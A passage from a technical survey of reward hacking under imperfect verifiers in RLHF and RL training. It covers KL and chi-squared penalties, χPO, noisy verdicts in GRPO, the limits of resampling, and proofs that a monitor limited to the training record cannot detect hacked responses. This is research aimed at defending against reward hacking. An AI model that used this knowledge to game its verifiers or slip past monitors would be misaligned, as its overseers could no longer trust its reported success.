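In the earlier example with one overrated response, π_ref writes the worthless response once in 10,000 attempts and the best one 10% of the time. A policy that always writes the best response has a coverage coefficient of 10 and a KL divergence of 2.3 from π_ref. A KL limit of 2.3 also permits a policy that writes the worthless response 32% of the time, whereas a limit of 10 on the coverage coefficient permits a policy to write that response only 3% of the time.

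The next table gives the true value of the policy that maximises each penalised objective exactly.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The same β gives different strengths under the two penalties, so the rows are not like-for-like comparisons. At its best β, the KL penalty does almost as well as the chi-squared penalty, but it requires a more precise choice of β. The true value stays above 0.8 over a sixfold range of β with the KL penalty and over a roughly 600-fold range with the chi-squared penalty.

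The reason is the shape of the solutions. Under the KL penalty, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) grows exponentially with v(y)/β. Under the chi-squared penalty, it grows linearly:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (v(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With scores between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than about 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was under π_ref.

### χPO: the penalty during training

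*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) turns this penalty into a training method called χPO, which modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It treats β · ln z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), as the policy's implicit reward for a response y, and adjusts the policy until these rewards predict the labellers' choices. χPO replaces ln z with z + ln z and clips large differences between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair.

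The z comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from an additional KL penalty. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the solution can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability positive. The central step of the proof shows that the trained policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so Ĉ still cancels even though there is no separate verifier.

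If Π contains the optimum of the penalised objective, n preference pairs give, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V · e^(2R) · √(C* · ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where R is the largest possible true reward and V limits the differences in implicit reward. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model: when one response is far better than another, labellers almost always agree, and their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. It is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5.

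This rate requires a β that depends on C*. A user who doesn't know C* can set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound then grows linearly with C* instead of with √C*. In the simpler bound above, with ε_ref = 0.01 and C* = 100, choosing β = ε_ref raises the bound from 0.20 to 0.61. The paper shows that a single β can give the better rate against all comparison policies at once, but notes that it is unclear how to find this β from data.

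One of the paper's examples compares χPO with DPO. The reference policy produces a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. With constant probability, neither appears among the n preference pairs, so the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. No method can reliably find the best response from such data, but a good method should at least match the safe response. χPO matches it up to a loss of order 1/√n, while DPO's loss stays above a constant as n grows if β is at most 1/(2 ln n).

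DPO works in this example with a larger β. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.145, the KL-penalised policy loses only 0.03 relative to the safe response. The stronger claim, that no β works, depends on a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the model's summaries beat a baseline. The figures are percentage win rates, averaged over three runs.

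| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's standard setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the error. χPO's advantage appears at settings where DPO does very badly, which agrees with the calculation above. But χPO also stays much closer to π_ref at the same β, so some of the advantage may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. The experiment is also small, and its judge is itself a learned verifier.

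The theory assumes that labellers' choices follow from a single reward for each response. If preferences can be circular, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, there may be no such reward, and the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats. The paper proves that covering this policy well is not enough to learn it. In its counterexample, the policy's worst-case ratio is at most 2, yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 in one of two worlds, regardless of the amount of data.

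### Pessimism at inference time

*InferenceTimePessimism*, from the best-of-N paper by Huang and colleagues, applies the chi-squared penalty without training the policy. It draws N responses from π_ref, scores them, and finds the λ for which the average of max(0, (v − λ)/β) over the sample is 1. It then goes through responses from π_ref one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, (v − λ)/β), and returns the first one it accepts. The accepted response approximately follows the distribution that maximises the penalised objective. If it accepts none within N attempts, it returns one more draw from π_ref.

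In the example with the overrated response, choosing β from the bound gives β = 0.0032. Once the method has found λ, it needs about 42 attempts on average to accept a response. It reaches a true value of 0.896, slightly above the 0.894 that best-of-N reaches at its best N.

Here, unlike in best-of-N, β rather than N controls the exposure to rare verifier errors. N only needs to be large enough for the sampling to work, which takes about 1/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee holds for every larger N. As N grows, the true value can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. Simulating a KL-penalised policy in the same way can take a number of draws exponential in 1/β.

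Huang and colleagues also prove that some of the extra computation is unavoidable. On some well-covered problems, any algorithm limited to N draws, with N at most of order 1/ε_ref, has an optimality gap of about 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Matching the lower bound on the optimality gap therefore takes at least about 1/ε_ref draws. Best-of-N needs only about ε_ref^(−2/3) draws to reach its own guarantee, but that guarantee is weaker.

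The experiments used the same tasks and reward models as the best-of-N experiments. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 draws, accuracy changed by the following percentages.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +5.6 | +14.3 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.0 | +24.5 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM | +12.4 | +21.1 | +26.7 |

The method beat best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases. The clearest difference was with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N lost 5.6%, but many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. The right β depends on each prompt's ε_ref and C*. A user can estimate the average ε_ref over many prompts by labelling reference responses, but can't measure C* without knowing r*, because C* depends on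 how often π_ref produces responses as good as those of π*.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Some results on KL penalties look much more favourable than the bounds so far. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) show in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that a sample size of order 1/ε can be enough, whereas ordinary reward maximisation needs at least order 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, the two differ by a factor of 100.

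The improvement depends on measuring the gap in the penalised objective itself,

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let π_β be the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective with the true reward r*. Any policy π falls short of π_β on this objective by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). If π maximises the same objective with the verifier v in place of r*, and the verifier's errors are small, this shortfall is approximately the variance of the errors divided by 2β. With β = 0.1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 give a shortfall of about 0.002, and halving the errors cuts it to a quarter. Since fitting errors shrink as 1/√n with sample size n, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, and reducing it to ε takes a sample size of order 1/(βε).

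The 2024 result requires the reference policy π_ref to cover every response. This condition limits how far two candidate reward functions can differ on any response, relative to their average difference under π_ref. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires π_ref to cover only the penalised optimum π_β. Its algorithm fits a reward function by least squares, then lowers each response's score by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about that score. It maximises the KL-penalised objective using these lowered scores, so the guarantee comes from both pessimism and the KL penalty.

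They also prove a lower bound that has the same order in ε and grows in proportion to the largest ratio of π_β to π_ref. The upper and lower bounds nearly match, but they use different measures of coverage, and neither measure bounds the other up to a constant.

For penalties with stronger curvature, including the chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues obtain a sample size of order 1/(βε) with no coverage condition and no added pessimism. This is consistent with the lower bound for every algorithm, which grows with C*, again because the objective already penalizes each policy for poor coverage.

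Returning to the true objective brings the missing cost back. Suppose π̂ is within ε_reg of the best KL-penalised value. Since π* can't have a higher penalised value than π_β,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_reg + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε_reg + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

If π_ref succeeds at a pass-or-fail task with probability p, the closest policy that is always correct has a divergence of ln(1/p) from π_ref, or 2.3 when p = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the extra term alone is 0.23.

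To keep the total below 0.05, with half for each term, β must be at most about 0.011. Then 1/(βε_reg) is about 3,700, compared with 1/ε² = 400. In general it equals 4 · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/ε², so the faster rate disappears once β is small enough to make the true gap small. For the chi-squared penalty, the same step adds (β/2)(C* − 1). Making that term small requires β of order ε/C*, which makes the sample size of order C*/ε², as for χPO.

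The faster rate is therefore a real gain for someone who wants the penalised optimum itself, for example because staying near π_ref preserves fluency or variety. Someone who cares only about r* must choose β using KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is as hard to measure as C*.

### Heavy and light tails

When the verifier's scores have no upper limit, whether a KL penalty works depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can raise the verifier value without limit while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero.

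Suppose that under π_ref the verifier's overestimate exceeds t with probability t^(−3). A policy that moves a fraction 5/t of its probability to responses the verifier overestimates by more than t raises the average overestimate by about 5 or more. Its KL divergence from π_ref is at most (5/t) · ln(t³).

| Threshold t | Probability moved | KL divergence at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
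| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0002 |

The verifier value rises by a similar amount in both rows, but the true value can change by at most the probability moved. So for any fixed β, the policy can have a large penalised score while being only about as good as π_ref. A chi-squared penalty prevents this failure, because moving 0.5% of the probability to responses that had total probability 10^(−9) under π_ref makes C^π about 25,000.

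The paper's positive result requires errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward under π_ref. The penalised optimum weights each response by exp(v/β), which is exp(r*/β) times exp(error/β). When the errors are independent of r*, the second factor doesn't change the average true reward, so the policy has exactly the true value it would have with a perfect verifier and the same β, however large the errors are. Light tails are needed because otherwise the average of exp(error/β) may be infinite.

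It is hard for a verifier's errors to be independent of r*. A pass-or-fail verifier can overrate only wrong responses and underrate only correct ones, so any errors it makes depend on r*. The errors of a learned scorer with graded scores could be independent of r*, but users would have to show this for the rare, high-scoring responses that training favours. Capping the scores removes the heavy tail but doesn't make the errors independent of r*.

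### Verifiers that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the correlation q between v and r* on the reference policy's responses. It counts a loss of true value relative to π_ref as reward hacking. Let g be the increase in verifier value over π_ref, measured in standard deviations of v. The true value, measured in standard deviations of r*, then rises by at least

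(1/q) · [g − √((1 − q²) · (C^π − 1))].

This follows from splitting the verifier's score into a part proportional to r* and a remainder uncorrelated with r*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can gain at most √(C^π − 1) standard deviations on the remainder. Any increase in verifier value beyond that must come from r*.

On the median task, the correlation before training is 0.41. The trained policy gains 0.96 standard deviations of verifier value, with a coverage coefficient of 2.7. The square root in the formula is 1.19, so the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the true value falls. Filtering gains 1 standard deviation, with a coefficient of 2. The square root is 0.91, so the formula guarantees a true value of at least 0.50, and the actual value is 0.60.

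A max-min method from 2026 builds on the same idea and looks for the policy with the best worst case over the true rewards that fit the correlation. For a single prompt, this worst case has an exact form. The true value rises by at least

q · g − √((1 − q²) · (C^π − 1 − g²))

standard deviations. Filtering makes the square root zero, so its guaranteed true value on the median task is 0.60, exactly what it achieves. No policy can have a larger g either, because a filtered policy passes the verifier every time. For one prompt and a pass-or-fail verifier with positive correlation, the best worst-case policy is therefore the one that keeps π_ref's passing responses in their original proportions.

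Both approaches require q, which can be estimated from a sample of labelled reference responses. But a correlation over all prompts may mostly reflect which prompts are easy, and it shows little about how well the verifier ranks responses to the same prompt. If nobody can establish r*, the correlation can only be guessed.

### Stopping before the decline

The simplest way to limit how far a policy moves is to stop training early. The best-known evidence that this could help comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The study used a large reward model as r* and trained smaller ones on its labels, so it could track both the true reward and the smaller models' reward throughout policy optimisation. As Zhu and colleagues summarise the result, true reward first rises and then falls.

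The study fitted the true reward of best-of-N with the curve d(a − b · d), where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from π_ref. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(a − b · ln d). The constants a and b vary with the reward model, and fitting them requires true rewards from policies beyond the peak, so a user without those rewards can't compute where to stop.

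The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale because the bound on the verifier's overestimate grows in proportion to it. If the verifier's errors on reference responses have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the verifier overrates any policy by at most s · √(2 · KL). If s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows, quadrupling the labels allows four times the KL divergence under the same bound. But lowering the average error may not reduce s, because s also depends on rare errors.

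*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that needs no true rewards during training. For one prompt, represent each reward function as a list of its values for all possible responses, with the mean subtracted. Suppose the angle between the lists for v and r* is at most θ. A change in the policy's probabilities always raises the true value if its angle to the list for v is less than 90° − θ. Early in training, the policy can move straight in the direction of v. Once some probabilities reach zero, it has to turn away, and the rule stops training when the angle reaches 90° − θ.

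In the paper's tests, the rule prevented the decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. It is cautious because it protects against every reward function within the angle θ, even though further training would help under some of them. On the median task, the angle between v and r* is 90° if all four programs count equally, so the rule would allow no training, although filtering would improve the policy. The user must also supply θ, and computing it requires the true reward of every response, including those that π_ref almost never generates.

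## Random mistakes in pass-or-fail verifiers

The bounds so far allow for the worst possible pattern of verifier errors. A pass-or-fail verifier whose errors are random permits much stronger guarantees. Suppose that every correct response passes with probability TPR (the true positive rate, equal to 1 − ρ₋) and every wrong response passes with probability FPR (the false positive rate, ρ₊), regardless of anything else about the response. A policy that is correct with probability J(π) then passes with probability TPR · J(π) + FPR · (1 − J(π)), or

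J_v(π) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · J(π).

Statisticians call the difference TPR − FPR Youden's index; we write it as D. If D is positive, the verifier value ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, so the best policy under the verifier is also the best policy under r*. Subtracting the formula for two policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J_v(π_v) − J_v(π̂)] / D.

A verifier with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2 has D = 0.7. It passes a policy that solves 60% of its tasks 62% of the time, and a perfect policy 90% of the time. If the verifier gap is 0.035, the optimality gap is exactly 0.05. When π* is perfect, the earlier bound FN(π*) + FP(π̂) + ε_opt gives 0.145 for the same case. The bound is larger because it leaves out the correct responses of π̂ that the verifier rejects, which here almost cancel the rejected responses of π*.

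Unlike a single fixed mistake, random mistakes also don't make the verifier hackable. Every wrong response has the same chance of passing, so the policy can't raise its expected reward by switching from one wrong response to another.

Noise does increase the number of samples. To bring the optimality gap below ε, the procedure must bring the verifier gap below Dε, so Hoeffding's inequality now requires

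m ≥ (2/(D²ε²)) · ln(2|Π|/δ).

For the 100 checkpoints with ε = δ = 0.05, this is 13,542 programs per checkpoint at D = 0.7, about 74,000 at D = 0.3, and about 664,000 at D = 0.1. With an exact verifier, it is 6,636.

### Error rates that differ between prompts

If the rates depend on the prompt, the verifier value is the average of FPR(x) + D(x) · J_x(π), where J_x(π) is the policy's success rate on prompt x. The first term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The second term weights the success rate on each prompt by its index D(x), so training gives more weight to prompts on which the verifier is more reliable.

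This does no harm if Π contains a policy that is best on every prompt and D(x) is always positive. It can do harm if Π is restricted and doing better on some prompts means doing worse on others. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt and two policies, P and Q.

| Kind of prompt | Index D(x) | P solves | Q solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 0.9 | 80% | 60% |
| Poorly tested | 0.3 | 40% | 70% |

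Q has the higher true value, 0.65 against 0.60, but P's verifier value is higher by 0.045. If Π contains only these two policies, training with unlimited samples returns P and loses 0.05 in true value. Adding a policy that solves 80% of the first kind and 70% of the second would remove the conflict.

If every D(x) lies between D_min and D_max, the optimality gap is at most

[2ε_opt + (D_max − D_min) · A] / (D_max + D_min),

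where A is the average absolute difference between the success rates of π* and π̂ on a prompt. In the example this bound is 0.125. The weights can differ a lot in practice. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite, which rejected about half of the correct responses to the hardest problems and almost none of those to the easiest, would give the hard problems about half the weight of the easy ones if it accepted no wrong responses.

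### How noise affects GRPO

These results describe the best policy under the verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies how the policy changes as GRPO trains it on noisy verdicts. It treats each prompt as a bandit problem, meaning a repeated choice among a few options with uncertain rewards. The options are recurring ways of answering the prompt, some correct and some wrong, and p is the total probability the policy gives to the wrong ones.

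Subtracting the group's mean removes the FPR term. After division by the standard deviation, a correct response's average weight exceeds a wrong one's by D/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the verdicts. With one correct and one wrong option, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (D/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the policy must sample both kinds of response to learn the difference. The other arises because a softmax policy's probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1.

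Everything except D is positive, so the sign of D determines whether p rises or falls. If D is positive, p falls towards 0. If D is zero, p does not change systematically, and if D is negative, p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive index affects how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome. A KL penalty smooths this transition, and training then settles at an intermediate p, below the reference policy's error rate if D is positive and above it if D is negative.

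The paper estimates that an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but this holds only when σ(p) is about the same with and without noise. With TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2, the formula gives 70% of the noise-free speed when half the responses are wrong. The speed drops to 45% when 5% are wrong and to 36% when 95% are wrong.

To test the transition, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. They treated a test suite's verdicts as ground truth and flipped them at random, independently for each response. The table gives accuracy on 594 validation problems, averaged over five runs. The base model scored 12.8%.

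| Index | FPR | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the model in every row. With TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2, training gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with clean verdicts. The runs were too short to show whether training with noisy verdicts eventually catches up.

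The collapse in the last row is much larger than the model predicts for an index only slightly below zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy writes longer responses, which then exceed the length limit and score zero. That would lower the index further, but it would also mean some of the errors in this run were no longer random.

The two rows with an index of 0.3 show that false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper presents this as support for its result on the last stage of training, when p is close to 0. But that result implies that false negatives do more damage, because the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² without them and only like 1/t with them. The result also has little bearing on a model that fails four problems in five.

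The model's main equation explains the ordering better. At 12.8% accuracy, passes are rare and σ(p) is small, so D/σ(p) is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. With the experiment's groups of eight, many groups contain no pass, and the two figures become 0.75 and 0.60, still in the observed order.

### Correcting the rewards

If people know the error rates, they can correct for the noise on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to do this. Its theory assumes that the rates are the same for every prompt and response, that correctness is the only feature of a response that affects its verdict, and that D is positive.

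The backward correction replaces each verdict v with (v − FPR)/D, where D = TPR − FPR. With TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2, a pass becomes 1.14 and a failure becomes −0.29. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, so the corrected reward gives an unbiased estimate of J(π). But the corrected reward spans a range of 1/D instead of 1, so the number of samples needed still grows as 1/D².

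The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by v − TPR, which is 0.1 for a pass and −0.9 for a failure. These weights average 0 over correct responses and −0.7 over wrong ones, so the average update lowers the probability of wrong responses and equals D times the gradient from clean rewards.

With constant rates, neither correction changes which policy is best, since J_v and J already agree on that. The backward correction is still useful when rates vary by prompt, because dividing by each prompt's own D(x) removes the unequal weights seen in the example with P and Q. It also restores the intended strength of a KL penalty. Without the correction, maximising D · J(π) − β · KL is the same as maximising J(π) with a penalty of β/D, so an index of 0.7 turns a β of 0.1 into 0.14.

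Ordinary GRPO cancels both corrections because they only shift and rescale the verdicts, and normalising within the group reverses any such change. So the paper skips normalisation and uses the corrected values directly as weights. Its comparisons with uncorrected GRPO therefore combine the effect of the corrections with the effect of removing normalisation.

In tests with real verifier errors, the main reward came from a rule-based checker of maths answers. A small language-model verifier rechecked a random 10% of the rejected responses to keep a running estimate of the false-negative rate for the forward correction. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

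| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With rechecks | With rechecks and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The combined method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The estimate of the false-negative rate assumes that every response the checker passed is correct and that the second verifier is right whenever it overturns a rejection.

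Knowing the error rate may not have caused the improvement. Adding the same constant to every response's weight doesn't change the expected gradient, as the paper acknowledges, so the forward correction points in the right direction on average even with a wrong estimate of TPR. In a test with synthetic noise, results hardly changed when the correction used a false-negative rate (1 − TPR) that was off by up to 0.1. The gains may come largely from how the new weights behave in small groups.

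Another experiment deliberately violated the assumption of constant error rates. The verifier passed 20% of wrong responses. It failed 5% of correct responses in some answer formats and 45% in others, so the index was 0.75 and 0.35, respectively. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

The decline is hard to reconcile with the theory of Rad and colleagues, because a correct response in any format was still far more likely to pass than a wrong one. It also differs from their experiment at an index of 0.7, where uncorrected GRPO achieved most of the possible gain. So a positive index is not enough to predict that a practical training run will improve a model.

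### The limit of resampling

A different line of work reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about false positives. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study systems that draw responses from a fixed model until one passes the verifier. If the model solves a task with probability a, the share of accepted responses that are correct is

a · TPR / [a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR].

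With a = 5%, TPR 1 and FPR 5%, the probability that an accepted response is correct is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0475), or 51%. With TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.2, it falls to 19%. As with best-of-N on the median task, drawing more responses doesn't make an accepted one more likely to be correct.

If tasks differ in difficulty, the accuracy of accepted responses falls as the system makes more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones.

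A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. Most easy tasks are then finished, so the figure falls to 58% for programs accepted on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and it approaches 37% on later attempts. With unlimited attempts, the system answers about 72% of all tasks correctly. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate of 0.56 would overestimate this share as 84%.

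If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts in this example, even if computation is free. In the paper's experiments, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models.

Those experiments used the HumanEval tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ suite as the ground truth. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models, mainly on tasks with poor tests. For several weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that the same limit applies to models trained on filtered responses, but they didn't test this.

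### Redrawn and fixed errors

In the example with 5% base accuracy, the index is 0.95. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that training will bring accuracy close to 100%, whereas resampling stops at 51%. This is partly because resampling leaves the policy unchanged. If the policy learns to imitate the accepted responses perfectly, its accuracy rises to 51%, and its new responses can be filtered again.

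The result of the second round depends on the kind of error. If the verifier's errors are redrawn at each check, only 5% of the remaining wrong responses pass. Correct responses then make up 0.513/(0.513 + 0.487 × 0.05), or about 95%, of those accepted. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct response by TPR/FPR, which exceeds 1 exactly when Youden's index is positive.

If the errors are fixed, so that the same wrong responses always pass, the verifier accepts every response the retrained model writes. The second round therefore removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 51%.

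| Rounds of filtering and retraining | TPR 1, FPR 0.05, redrawn | TPR 1, FPR 0.05, fixed | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2, redrawn | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 95% | 51% | 52% | 19% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 51% | 83% | 19% |

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Rad and colleagues drew new errors for every response, while Stroebl and colleagues used a test suite, which gives the same program the same verdict each time. Although *Rate or Fate?* cites incomplete unit tests as a reason to study noise, its experiments don't reproduce the errors such tests make.

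On the median task, the suite's index before training is 0.75 − 0.33, or 0.42, so training should have improved the policy if the suite's errors were random. Instead the true value fell, because program B passes every time. The pass rate alone shows that the errors aren't random. With random errors, no policy can pass more often than TPR, here 75%, but the trained policy passes 98% of the time. A pass rate above TPR doesn't always mean reward hacking, though, since a policy may also have learned to avoid answer formats that the verifier wrongly rejects.

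An audit can distinguish redrawn errors from fixed ones by checking the same responses again. A single check of each response isn't enough, because both kinds of error can produce the same TPR and FPR. Let f(y) be the probability that a wrong response y passes a single check. Filtering keeps wrong responses in proportion to f(y), so the false-positive rate in the next round is the average of f² divided by the average of f, with both averages taken over the original wrong responses. This ratio is also the probability that an accepted wrong response passes a second, independent check.

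For example, a language-model judge might pass 41% of the wrong responses that contain a certain phrase and 1% of the others. If 10% of wrong responses contain the phrase, the judge still passes 5% of wrong responses overall. But wrong responses that pass the first check pass a second one 34% of the time, so with 5% base accuracy and a TPR of 1, accuracy after the second round is 76% instead of 95%.

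Rerunning the verifier on the same text can also make errors look more permanent than they are. In the experiment with format-dependent noise, a hash of the prompt's source, the reference answer and the response text determined whether each verdict was flipped, so an identical response always got the same verdict, but a reworded one got a new draw. To find out whether a policy can rely on an error, people also need to check responses that make the same mistake in different words.

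## Systematic accepted errors and the need for independent checks

A wrong response that exploits a fixed verifier error always earns the same reward as a correct one. Whether training makes these responses more common depends on the initial policy and on how its parameters link one response to another. People can't tell from the verifier's verdicts whether this is happening, so they need labels from another source and have to decide which responses to label.

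### How the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so each response is correct, hacked (wrong but accepted) or rejected. Let p be the pass rate, J_v(π), and let q be the hacked share, the fraction of passing responses that are wrong. A response from the policy is correct with probability p(1 − q) and hacked with probability pq, which is the policy's false-positive mass FP(π).

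They model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. The pass rate can then never fall, but the hacked share can move either way. If p and q change at rates p′ and q′, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q) · p′ − p · q′.

A higher pass rate increases the number of correct responses, while a larger share of hacks among the passing responses reduces it. If the reduction exceeds the increase at some moment, verifier reward rises while correctness falls. Under gradient flow, this is the only way that can happen.

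The hacked share grows when the sum of two forces, hack bias and correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive. Hack bias, which is never negative, arises because training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of the passing responses. Leakage depends on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. For example, on the median task, learning to sort makes programs A and B more likely and program C less likely. Leakage is positive and adds to hack bias if learning to sort helps the simpler program B more than A, but is negative and works against hack bias if it helps A more.

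In the simplest case, the policy has one response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows exactly when it is above one half. The following values show how gradient flow changes a policy that starts with 20% correct, 30% hacked and 50% rejected responses.

| Pass rate | Correct | Hacked | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
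| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 63% |
| 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 83% |

Correctness rises at first because the pass rate grows quickly. Once few rejected responses remain, the share of hacks can grow only if the share of correct responses shrinks. If a policy instead starts with 30% correct and 20% hacked responses, the values in the two columns swap, and the policy ends up 82% correct.

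Moya and colleagues don't claim that every neural policy behaves like this. In their simulations, responses shared parameters, and two thirds of them passed the verifier at the start. When 10% of the passing responses were hacks, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. But changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or remove it, so the initial share of hacks is not enough to predict the outcome.

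### What the training record cannot reveal

A training run leaves a record of prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with only this record cannot reliably detect whether hacks exist or identify which passing responses are hacks. They also prove that a controller with only this record cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

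The proofs compare different notions of correctness that fit the same verdicts. In the table above, suppose the responses labelled "hacked" were actually correct and those labelled correct were actually hacked. The verifier would return the same verdicts, the algorithm would make the same updates, and the pass rate would still climb from 0.50 to 0.99, but correctness would end at 82% instead of 17%.

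For detection, a monitor receives the same record whether some passing responses are hacks or all of them are correct. It raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. For identification, a monitor's verdict on a passing response is right under one labelling and wrong under the swapped one. Its error probabilities under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For control, any update that makes hacks rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other. Neither a longer record nor a randomised monitor or controller helps.

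*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses an earlier form of this argument. If there are no limits on how the observed reward can be corrupted, a true reward function and its mirror image (1 minus the reward) can produce the same observations, even though a policy that does well under one does badly under the other.

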